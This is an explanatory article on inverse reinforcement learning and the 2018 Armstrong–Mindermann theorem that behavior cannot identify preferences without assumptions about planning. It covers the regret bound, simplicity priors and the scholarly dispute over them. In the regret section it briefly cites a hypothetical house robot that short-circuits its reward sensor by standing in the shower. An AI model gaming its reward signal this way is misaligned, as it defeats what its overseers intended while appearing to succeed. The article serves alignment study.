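# Responses to the 2018 theorem that behavior alone cannot reveal human preferences

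## Inferring preferences from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. It belongs to machine learning, where engineers hoped that computers could learn goals from human example, and it resembles how economists infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases. Any such inference needs an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if an observer assumes nothing about how a person plans, the person's behavior is consistent with any preferences. They presented the paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018, and researchers have since responded in several ways.

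### Policies and reward functions

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it could meet. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and researchers use it as a formal stand-in for preferences. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function written by a programmer and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with the policy, or samples of it, and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

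Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the problem in this form. They assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally, and they described its world as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Their central theorem gives the exact condition under which a policy π is optimal for a reward function R. For every alternative action a,

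(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state. P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows its policy, and P_a holds the corresponding probabilities when it takes action a. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality holds when, in every state, the policy's action leads to at least as much expected future reward as action a does.

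Many reward functions satisfy this condition. The function that gives zero everywhere always does, because every policy is optimal when all policies earn the same reward. In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called this surplus of solutions degeneracy. They dealt with it using heuristics, chiefly by picking the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. This method produces an answer, but the preference for sharp separation comes from the researchers, not the data.

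A simpler plan would be to copy the policy without inferring a reward, which is enough for some purposes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish engineers who want good imitation, and need not care whether the learned reward matches what the demonstrator had in mind, from researchers who want to know the person's actual preferences. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, imitation falls short when the machine has to outperform the human or work in new surroundings, or when people need to interpret what it has learned. For example, someone who has only copied a colleague's route to lunch is stuck if the street is closed, but someone who knows the colleague was going to the café can find another way there. Ng and Russell's reason for inferring the reward was that it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task,"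 which Jordan Alexander repeated in *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient.

Writing the reward function by hand is often not a practical alternative to inferring it from behavior. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it is easier to watch a good driver than to specify exactly how the things a good driver cares about trade off against one another.

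### Two ambiguities known before 2018

The zero reward is only the simplest example of how behavior underdetermines preferences. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided the remaining ambiguity into two kinds, representational and experimental.

Representational ambiguity arises because different reward values can describe the same preferences, just as dollars and cents can describe the same price. Adding the same constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every possible environment. For example, subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which describes the same preferences over the four states. Amin and Singh therefore set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 by convention, and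 considered this ambiguity resolved. They did not require algorithms to identify an agent with constant reward, since such an agent may behave in any way, including exactly as an agent with real preferences would.

Experimental ambiguity arises when an observer sees a person's behavior in too few environments. A person who walks into the only open restaurant on a street may love it or may just prefer it to going hungry. If two restaurants were open, the person's choice would rule out some explanations. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can choose the environments freely can remove this ambiguity altogether, with surprisingly few experiments.

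*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives an easy-to-follow version of the procedure. In every state except one, the person can either stay or move to a reference state whose reward is fixed at zero. The experimenter adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and observes whether she stays or leaves. If she stays, the state's reward plus the bonus or penalty must be at least zero, and if she leaves, it must be at most zero. The experimenter then adjusts the bonus or penalty and repeats, halving the range of possible rewards each round. With rewards between −1 and 1, seven rounds determine every reward to within 0.01, and ten rounds to within 0.001. The number of rounds needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration covers all of them.

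The procedure depends on the person always choosing correctly. If she stays in a bad state even once out of habit, the search permanently discards the half of the range that contains the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann later added a third ambiguity, which arises when the observed agent is not optimal. Adding more environments does not necessarily resolve it.

### Noisy rationality

IRL researchers knew that people make mistakes. Their usual allowance for it is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that a person takes better options more often than worse ones:

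P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. With two options, the odds for a given β depend only on the gap between their values. An option that is better by 1 has odds of about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1, a probability of 73 percent, and about 150 to 1 at β = 5. Skalse and Abate count this model among the three standard models of behavior in the field, along with perfect optimality and a variant called causal entropy maximization.

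*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the same exponential rule to whole routes instead of single actions, which can change the probability of each route. For example, if three equally good routes connect two places and two of them share their first stretch of road, the rule for routes gives each a third of the probability. The rule for actions gives half to the route that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the other two.

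Their test was large for its time. They collected location data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided it into about 13,000 trips. They used a fifth of the usable trips to learn what drivers seemed to avoid, such as certain turns and kinds of road, and then predicted the routes of the 7,403 trips they had held back. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that simply chose the fastest route and 77.3 percent for one that used the rule for single actions.

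Taxi driving fits the assumption of noisy rationality fairly well. A driver who misses a turn may err in one direction today and another tomorrow, and over thousands of trips such errors plausibly cancel out. But many human mistakes repeat in the same direction. In those cases noisy rationality fails, and more data makes the failure worse.

### The walker and the doughnut shop

An invented example, modeled on the street maps in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), makes the failure easy to compute. A walker sets out to eat lunch at a café two steps down the street. A doughnut shop is one step down the same street. A doughnut is worth +10 to her when she eats it and −9 one step later, when she feels ill and regrets it. The café meal is worth +9 when she gets there.

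Without discounting, the café is worth 9 and the doughnut 1. But she multiplies every reward by 1/(1 + delay), so an immediate reward counts in full, a reward one step away counts half, and a reward two steps away counts a third. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, and it makes her change her mind about lunch. Evans and colleagues illustrate the same kind of reversal with money: a person who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

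| Where she stands | Doughnut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the walk | 10/2 − 9/3 = 2 | 9/3 = 3 |
| At the shop door | 10/1 − 9/2 = 5.5 | 9/2 = 4.5 |

A woman sets off for a café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way and goes in for a doughnut. The food at each place is the same as when she set off, and only the time she would have to wait for it has changed. She does the same thing the next two days.

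An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality now observes her choices. To keep the arithmetic simple, it considers only two hypotheses: she values the doughnut shop more than the café by 1, or she values the café more than the doughnut shop by 1. With β = 1, she buys a doughnut each day with probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. Each doughnut therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers doughnuts by 0.73/0.27, which is e, or about 2.7. From even odds, three doughnuts bring the odds to 20 to 1, and ten bring them to about 22,000 to 1. The algorithm is then almost certain that she prefers doughnuts, although she set out to have lunch at the café.

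Changing β does not fix the problem. It changes how much each doughnut counts, but as long as β is positive, every doughnut counts toward the same conclusion. Including the true totals among the hypotheses would not help either. If the café is worth 9 and the doughnut 1, noisy rationality at β = 1 predicts about one doughnut in 3,000 walks, so ten in a row would rule out the truth even faster. The formula treats mistakes as accidents, which makes the same mistake in the same shop ten days in a row extremely unlikely.

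### Putting the bias into the model

Evans and colleagues proposed modeling people's systematic mistakes and inferring them along with their preferences. Otherwise, they argued, if a person smokes every day while wishing to quit, a model could predict her smoking very well and still fail to identify what she values.

They described an agent by five things: what it believes about the world, how much it values each outcome, how steeply it discounts, how noisy its choices are, and its type. The type settles whether the agent discounts at all and, if it does, whether it is naive or sophisticated. A naive agent expects its later self to weigh things as it does now, so it walks toward the café past the doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer street to avoid the shop. For any combination of the five, the model gives the probability of each path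 across the map. Bayes' rule then turns an observed path into probabilities over all the combinations:

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent)

They used uniform distributions over bounded ranges for the prior P(agent). Choices still followed the exponential formula, applied to discounted values.

Under the model, a single path that headed toward a vegetarian café but ended at a doughnut shop had two plausible explanations. Either the agent's choices were very noisy or the agent was naive. A naive agent must have valued the café more than the doughnuts, or it would not have set out for the café, but only moderately more, or it would have resisted the doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues stopped assuming that the agent knew the town, other explanations became possible. For example, an agent that took the long way to the café might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing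 that it was closed.

The model differed most from the usual method when the same agent had lunch three times and chose doughnuts twice. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and this rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of very noisy choices. A model without discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and could explain the one café visit only as noise.

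They then tested whether people draw the same inferences. In one experiment, 120 subjects saw earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café, then rated explanations for a new path. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about yielding to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 31 subjects saw the naive path and 40 the sophisticated one, without seeing earlier walks, and wrote their own explanations. The three best kinds of explanation for each path were the same for the subjects and the model, but false beliefs and plain preferences both ranked above temptation. Some subjects supposed, for instance, that the agent had not known about a nearer branch of the doughnut shop. In the last experiment, 50 subjects saw the three lunches, and 54 percent inferred a preference for the café.

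That 54 percent is the most important result for the walker, but it is weak, since its margin of error of 7 percentage points either way includes an even split. The experiment does show that about half of ordinary observers will set aside a simple count of choices, which noisy rationality cannot do. The figure also measures only agreement between onlookers and a model, because the agents were drawings on a map and had no wishes of their own to check the answer against. Evans and colleagues listed finding a standard other than human judgment as a priority for further work.

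The approach also recovers only the kinds of mistake that someone has thought to include. Evans and colleagues included false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, an idea they took from psychology and economics. The model would misdescribe a person with some other failing. Skalse and Abate, who later studied the effects of such mismatches, doubt that anyone will ever build a behavioral model without them, except perhaps in narrow domains.

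Even if the algorithm's list includes the right mistake, the walker's record may not be enough to identify it. Suppose two people are at the shop door, both with β = 1. One does not discount and likes doughnuts better than the café by 1. The other is the walker, who values the café at 9 and the doughnut at 1 but discounts, so that at the door the doughnut is ahead by 5.5 to 4.5. Because the gap is 1 in both cases, each buys a doughnut 73 percent of the time and has about a 4 percent chance of buying one ten days in a row. The ten days therefore provide no evidence for one explanation over the other, and which one the algorithm rates as more likely depends entirely on the probabilities it started with.

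Observing her in other situations helps up to a point. Suppose she could order lunch from the start of the street, with no chance to change it. Under the discounting explanation she would favor the café by 3 to 2, while a doughnut lover would still favor doughnuts, so ten advance orders from the café would support discounting by 22,000 to 1. But another explanation fits her choices at the door and her advance orders equally well. Perhaps she likes doughnuts and sees this clearly at the door, but orders wrongly from a distance because she wants to think of herself as someone who eats sensibly. The two explanations can fit all the same choices but differ on which ones are mistakes.

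### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made the general form of this point before the theorem, in a post called "The easy goal inference problem is still hard." He called the plan to watch people, infer what they want and help them get it a particularly promising angle on AI safety. But he worried about its assumption that one can model a human as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values that the human is imperfectly pursuing. To isolate this problem, he supposed that we had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he considered it a wide-open problem to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

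Christiano's reasoning starts from the purpose of IRL. If the aim is to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But many of the hoped-for uses require a machine to decide better than any available expert, and a perfectly accurate model of a person leads to perfect mimicry "and no farther." Any improvement must come from the model of the person's errors, which separates the behavior worth copying from the mistakes. The error models in use were very simple, such as random noise or a random choice weighted toward better actions. Christiano argued that people are nothing like rational agents with noise added. The brain is a product of evolution, and he thought that if there is a principled answer to what it optimizes, the likeliest candidate was something like reproductive success, which is not the goal that someone trying to help a person wants to find.

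He also did not expect a model of human imperfection to be easier to write out than a complete model of human behavior. Standard training does not help, because it rewards accurate prediction, and two models can predict the walker's lunches equally well even if only one treats the doughnut as a lapse. He allowed that more cognitive science might settle the question, but thought it more likely to show that the question was badly posed.

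He made an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple error model is nearly right. Inferring goals already worked well enough for these tasks, but he did not expect it to work for designing a city or running a company. He argued from how little progress anyone had made and from the lack of a criterion for telling good decisions from bad ones, but he did not prove that such a criterion could not be found.

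## What the 2018 theorem proves

Armstrong and Mindermann proved the part of Christiano's claim that concerns behavior alone. They then asked whether a preference for simple explanations could pick out a sensible reward function, and they proved part of their answer and argued for the rest.

### Planners and compatible pairs

The setting is close to the one Ng and Russell used, but each action in each state has its own reward, a number between −1 and 1. Armstrong and Mindermann added the planner, p, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. It represents everything that lies between wanting and acting, including foresight, impatience and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function together form a planner-reward pair, (p, R). The pair is compatible with a policy π if the planner turns the reward function into that policy:

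p(R) = π

In the doughnut example, the planner is the walker's hyperbolic discounting, and the reward function holds her values for the doughnut, the illness afterwards and the café meal. Dividing all three values by ten would bring them into the permitted range without changing her choices. Together, the planner and reward function produce a policy of walking toward the café and then entering the shop. If she valued the illness at −12 instead of −9, the same planner would produce a policy of walking past the shop, because at its door the doughnut would be worth 10 − 12/2 = 4 against 4.5 for the café.

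So a planner specifies what a person would do under every set of preferences she might have. Because the walker has only one set, an observer never learns what she would do if she wanted something else.

Armstrong and Mindermann grant the observer perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment, so he can already predict every action and would learn nothing by watching longer. The walker's policy includes the advance orders that helped to distinguish her from a doughnut lover, and whatever she would do if someone manipulated her. For convenience, they use policies that pick one definite action in each state, but a state can include the whole history so far, and the results also cover behavior that looks random. No real observer knows this much, so a real observer cannot work out anything from behavior that this one cannot.

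### Any reward fits any behavior

Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove the theorem, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p returns π for R. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial.

For the walker, this planner amounts to the rule "whatever you want, set off for the café and then go in for a doughnut." It can be paired with a reward function that favors café lunches, doughnuts, feeling ill, or avoiding both shops, and each pair reproduces all her lunches exactly. No one would take this planner seriously as an account of a person, because we assume that people who want different things act differently. That is an assumption about planners, which we did not learn from watching the walker.

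The other half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce the policy will do so under some reward function. Behavior therefore rules out only planners that could never lead to it, such as one that avoids doughnut shops whatever the reward. The observer learns which rewards go with which planners. If the walker plans perfectly, she must have wanted to start toward the café and end up with a doughnut, but if she is impatient, she may have wanted the café all along.

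In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) reread the restaurant experiments of Evans and colleagues in this light. They were not surprised that the inference worked well, because the experiments allowed only six kinds of planner, none of which worked against its own interests. Even then, some results left two explanations open, such as that an agent was either very noisy or naive. Armstrong and Mindermann did not mean this as a criticism, since nobody can infer preferences from behavior without some such restriction.

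*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the theorem for the claim that methods based on behavior alone must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof of a related point about archives of personal data. Suppose two worlds would produce the same archive, but the best action is a₀ in one and a₁ in the other. A procedure that uses only the archive must choose a₀ with the same probability in both worlds, and likewise a₁. These two probabilities add to at most 1, so at least one is at most 1/2. The procedure therefore fails at least half the time in one of the worlds, however long the archive is.

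If a café lover and a doughnut lover would leave the same record, a friend who orders lunch for the walker from her record alone cannot tell which she is. The proposition rules out learning what she likes from more of the same data, but not from another kind of data, such as asking her.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that, in the worst case, even a cautious machine cannot act reasonably well without knowing the reward. They used a bound on regret, which is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one for a given reward function.

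Suppose a machine must choose once between options A and B on someone's behalf. Either A is worth +1 to her and B is worth −1, or the reverse. The machine has no evidence about which is true.

| The machine's policy | Regret if A is worth +1 | Regret if B is worth +1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always choose B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Flip a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The largest possible regret is 2, from getting −1 when +1 was available. The coin flip earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 whether A or B is good. No policy has a lower worst-case regret. If the machine chooses A with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) when A is good and 2q when B is good. These add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1.

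Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had proved the general version for a different problem. They studied agents that receive a reward signal which may be wrong. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They showed that if the true reward and the error could both be anything, no policy can guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that having no idea of the reward function is equivalent to having a signal with arbitrary errors, so the same bound applies:

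max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The general proof works like the coin flip. Any reward function R has a negative, −R, which gives −1 wherever R gives +1. A policy's total under −R is the negative of its total under R, so its regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst totals that any policy could collect under R. At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half that gap. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound. By Theorem 1, R and −R both fit the person's behavior, so observing her does not rule out either.

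Everitt and colleagues applied this to the robot. It does badly if it stays in the shower and the shower reading is false, or if it leaves to bake cakes and the cake reading is false. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an even smaller example, with two states and a reward for being in one of them. If the agent does not know which state is rewarded, it can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half of the attainable value whichever state it is. Doing nothing does not avoid the problem in general, because the person may have preferences about that too.

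The bound concerns the worst case, so it does not predict that a typical machine would lose half of what it could gain. Someone who thought most people dislike being ill could assign probabilities to reward functions and do much better on average, but those probabilities would not come from observed behavior. Everitt and colleagues did not find their result surprising, since a signal with unlimited errors has no connection to the truth. They took it as a reason to state exactly how the signal relates to the truth.

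### Occam's razor

Machine learning has similar theorems, called No Free Lunch theorems, which seldom trouble engineers. In principle any pattern can continue in any way, so no prediction method works for all possible patterns. In practice the world is fairly regular, and a learner that favors simple explanations does well. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, ought to count against a planner that ignores what a person wants but happens to produce her exact behavior.

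Occam's razor matters more here than it does in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, compares the problem to a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The angel theory and general relativity make the same predictions, so no experiment can distinguish them and nothing practical depends on the choice. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions about her, but a machine trying to satisfy one would act very differently from a machine trying to satisfy the other. A reader of the post gave an example of two accounts that can agree about everything a coffee drinker does. One treats her coffee drinking as a mistake that she would rather stop making. The other treats her not taking heroin as the mistake, since she would want more of it once she had tried it.

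To test the razor, Armstrong and Mindermann needed an exact measure of simplicity, so they used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. A simplicity prior turns these lengths into probabilities, typically by halving an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit. An explanation ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely.

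This measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. Switching between two languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct account of human preferences and every other account requires a very long program. Applying Occam's razor in that language would give the correct account, but only because the designer already knew it.

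### The degenerate pairs

No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because a program for the pair needs only a few more instructions to run the planner on the reward function and output the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann looked for pairs whose shortest descriptions are barely longer than the policy's, and found three, shown here for the walker.

| Pair | What the planner does | What the reward function gives | What a machine maximizing this reward would do |
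|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner with zero reward | Returns her policy for any reward function | 0 for every action | Treat every lunch as equally good |
| Greedy planner with a reward for doing what she did | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action she takes in each situation, 0 for the others | Have her do exactly what she does now |
| Anti-greedy planner with a penalty for doing what she did | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action she takes in each situation, 0 for the others | Prevent everything she does now |

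Each pair is compatible with her policy. The indifferent planner returns that policy for any reward function, including zero. At the shop door, the greedy planner chooses going in because it has a reward of 1, against 0 for walking on. The anti-greedy planner is given −1 for going in and 0 for walking on, and it also chooses going in because it picks the lower reward.

These pairs are degenerate because they are easy to describe but give no sensible account of what she wants. Under the indifferent pair, she has no preferences. Under the greedy pair, she cannot make mistakes, so the doughnut she regretted was exactly what she wanted. Under the anti-greedy pair, everything she has ever done is a mistake, including both setting off for the café and entering the doughnut shop.

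These pairs are also short. The program for the greedy planner needs a loop that compares actions and keeps the best. The matching reward function looks up what the walker does in a situation and returns 1 if the action is the same and 0 otherwise. All the complicated information about her is in the description of her policy, which any compatible pair has to contain anyway.

Armstrong and Mindermann made this precise with a condition on the programming language. They listed four conversions. Three of them each recover the policy from any compatible pair and build a different one of the three degenerate pairs. The fourth negates both the planner and the reward function. A language is *c*-reasonable if none of these conversions lengthens the shortest program by more than *c* bits. They also treated two pairs as comparable in complexity if their lengths differ by at most *c*, and counted a pair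 among the simplest if its length is within *c* of the shortest.

Their Proposition 7 states that in a *c*-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs compatible with the policy. They prove this by converting the simplest compatible pair into a degenerate one. The conversion adds at most *c* bits, so the result is within *c* bits of the minimum.

The proposition shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. It also leaves open how small *c* must be for a language to count as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann asked only that *c* be intuitively low, and noted that what makes a programming language reasonable is an old open problem. Still, ordinary programming languages can express the conversions in a few lines. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, cautioned in a note above a repost of Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values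 whatsoever…* that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the other ways machine learning penalizes complicated answers. He did think it was suggestive about them.

### The negated twin

The conversion that adds two minus signs leads to a separate result, and it applies to sensible pairs as well as silly ones. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then proceeds as p would:

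−p(R) = p(−R)

If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, then so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. Proposition 8 states that in a *c*-reasonable language the two pairs have comparable complexity, since converting either one into the other adds at most *c* bits.

Suppose the hyperbolic-discounting account of the walker is correct. Its twin reverses all her tastes, so the café is worth −9, the doughnut −10 and the illness +9. The twin's planner discounts in the same way but picks the option with the lowest discounted value. At the start of the walk, the café comes to −9/3 = −3 and the doughnut to −10/2 + 9/3 = −2, so she sets off for the café. At the door, the doughnut comes to −5.5 and the café to −4.5, so she goes in for the doughnut. Each value is the original with its sign reversed, and she makes the same choices.

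The regret bound relied on a pair of opposites like this one. In the coin-flip example, a machine could not rule out either of two exactly opposite rewards. Here it has the same difficulty even after seeing all of the walker's behavior and applying a simplicity prior. Depending on the language, one twin may start with a small advantage, since the minus signs can make one description a few bits longer than the other. No observation can change that advantage, because both twins predict the same actions. The argument works even if the correct account of the walker is very simple, since its twin would be about as simple.

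### What Armstrong and Mindermann only conjectured

Theorem 1 holds without conditions, and Propositions 7 and 8 hold for any *c*-reasonable language. To conclude that the razor would mislead an observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also needed Conjecture 9, that a sensible pair is not among the simplest. If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior favors the degenerate pairs over the sensible one. For example, a sensible pair 100 bits longer than the greedy pair would start out about 10³⁰ times less likely, and no amount of observed behavior would reduce that factor. If the conjecture is false, the sensible pair may compete with the degenerate ones, but so would its negated twin.

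Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove the conjecture because they had no formal definition of a sensible pair, by which they meant one that agrees with human judgments about who is being rational and when. Writing those judgments down exactly would solve most of the original problem. They instead gave three arguments for the conjecture.

Judgments about irrationality contain far more information than people notice. With anchoring bias, for example, an irrelevant number affects how people value things. In a well-known experiment, people who first considered the last digits of their social security number offered more for goods if those digits were high. A sensible planner has to specify how strongly the number affects this person, for this product, in this setting, and do the same for every other bias. The task looks easy because people readily judge each other's lapses, but plenty of things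 that people do easily have proved hard to program.

This alone would not settle the matter, because the policy is complicated too. If a short program could work out all of someone's biases from her policy, the sensible pair would add very little to the policy's length, just as the degenerate pairs do. They next argue that such a program is unlikely to exist, and their case depends mostly on this argument. Even given the whole policy, a sensible account depends on many judgments that could have gone another way. In the walker's case, someone has to decide whether her lapse was the doughnut or the advance order, and her policy does not mark either as a lapse. Each such decision makes the account longer because it adds information that is not in the policy.

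Their remaining argument is that past attempts to derive a simple account of human preferences from behavior have failed. This is the weakest of the three, since a simple account could exist and still be hard to find.

In the earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann made a more formal argument. For each state, they took the immediate reward of the action the person chose and subtracted the highest immediate reward available there. The result is 0 in every state for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and −1 in every state for the anti-greedy pair. For a sensible pair it should vary in complicated ways, because people make mistakes and good plans often pass up an immediate reward for a later one. They proved that if no short program can compute these numbers from the policy, the sensible pair is more complex than all three degenerate pairs. The proof is sound, but its condition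 comes close to assuming the point in dispute, and they acknowledged that a simple way to compute the numbers from the policy would undermine the argument. Other researchers have since disputed the conjecture. An appendix to the paper considers other measures of simplicity, such as ones that count computing time.

### Hume and the missing premise

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of a much older problem. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that writers on morality slide from describing how things are to stating how they ought to be. Pigden notes in *Hume on Is and Ought* that this paragraph closes the section on whether moral distinctions come from reason. The usual summary, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume (1711—1776)*, is that nobody can deduce statements of obligation from statements of fact alone. In Armstrong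 and Mindermann's version, the person's behavior takes the place of "is" and her reward function takes the place of "ought." The observer cannot infer the reward function from the behavior without a premise about how the reward affects the behavior.

They also put the gap in terms of probability. To update his beliefs about a reward function R after seeing a policy π, an observer needs to know how likely that policy would be if R were correct. That means adding up the possibilities over all planners:

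P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The last term, P(p), is the probability of each planner before anyone observes the person's behavior. Without it, the left side cannot be calculated. Assuming noisy rationality puts all the probability on one planner, while Evans and colleagues spread it over their short list of planners.

Calling the theorem an instance of Hume's argument overstates the similarity. Hume was writing about what people are obliged to do, while a reward function is meant to describe what one person wants, which most people would call a fact about her. But in both arguments, the premises contain only descriptions and the conclusion contains something more, so an extra premise has to connect them.

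Armstrong and Mindermann call that extra premise a normative assumption, meaning any assumption that lets an observer choose between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. Such pairs lead to exactly the same observations, so the assumption cannot come from observation. In their example, a contestant at a spelling bee gets the word "normative" wrong, curses, calls himself an idiot and looks at his feet. On its own, this is just more behavior, and a planner that ignores rewards reproduces it perfectly. If the observer assumes that people tend to express shame after failing to get what they want, the outburst becomes evidence that he wanted to spell the word correctly.

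Armstrong used a toy agent to show that such assumptions are needed even when the agent is simple. The agent presses one button over and over. If an outsider presses a control button, the agent switches to a second button, and if the outsider presses the control again, it switches back. The observer knows this entire program. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button, and the control works like forced brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the control frees it from a tiresome social duty. Or perhaps the control changes which button gives it pleasure, and it is rational throughout. All three readings fit the program, so an observer who prefers one is relying on a view about what counts as interference.

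People make such judgments about each other all the time, and often agree. A friend of the walker might say that she meant to go to the café and gave in. In their conclusion, Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this agreement needs explaining, because the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If behavior and a bias toward simple explanations are not enough, people must share further assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People cannot have learned these assumptions by observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann suggested looking for the smallest set of such assumptions that would let a machine infer the rest from data.

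This conclusion rests partly on Conjecture 9, since it assumes that simplicity fails in practice. The negated twin supports the conclusion without the conjecture. People rarely suspect each other of steadily pursuing the opposite of what they want, and they could not have learned from observation to rule this out. Shared assumptions would explain why people agree, but would not show that they are right. People also don't share the assumptions completely, since Evans and colleagues' subjects split almost evenly over what the agent with the three lunches preferred.

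## The dispute over whether simplicity is enough

Conjecture 9, that a sensible account of a person is not among the simplest, is the weakest part of the case against Occam's razor. A reviewer questioned an earlier form of it before the paper appeared. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, later argued that the paper's support for it fails.

### The NeurIPS reviews

The third reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission thought it a novel and important insight that simplicity priors do not help, but wanted firmer support for it. The submitted version contained a proof of what became Conjecture 9. The proof assumed that describing a person's policy together with her mistakes takes over 5C more bits than describing the policy alone, where C is a constant that limits how much certain conversions can lengthen a program. The reviewer suspected that Armstrong and Mindermann had picked the number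 5 to make the proof work, and pointed out that the paper did not give the size of C.

A large C weakens the result because it makes the assumption harder to satisfy and lets "among the simplest" cover more pairs. The number of pairs covered grew with 2^(4C), a factor of about 10¹²⁰ if C were 100 bits. In their reply, the authors explained why the mistakes are complex. The reviewer found this convincing and raised the score. The published paper replaces the proof with the conjecture and still gives no upper limit for its constant.

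The same reviewer did not think the regret result was new, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound. The authors' reply did not change the reviewer's mind on this, and the objection is fair.

The first reviewer doubted that the paper would have much impact because it made strong claims without any experiment on people. The reviewer also argued that engineers already knew their methods might not recover the true reward, but still got good enough performance from them. That objection is reasonable for a machine that only has to match a person, but not for one that has to correct the person's mistakes. The second reviewer praised the paper's quality, originality and significance, and thought it gave a theoretical reason to keep modeling human irrationality.

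### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo read the paper as arguing that degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest way to generate the person's policy, while the sensible pair is much more complex than that. He accepted the first claim but disputed the second. His Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis states that the sensible pair is itself the simplest way to generate the policy.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all the walker's lunches stores her values for the café, the doughnut and the illness, and discounts them hyperbolically. The greedy pair's program has to contain a description of her policy, and the shortest description is this same program. The greedy pair is therefore the sensible pair plus some extra code. If the extra code takes 20 bits, a simplicity prior makes the sensible pair about a million times more likely. This is consistent with Proposition 7, which does not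 identify the simplest pair.

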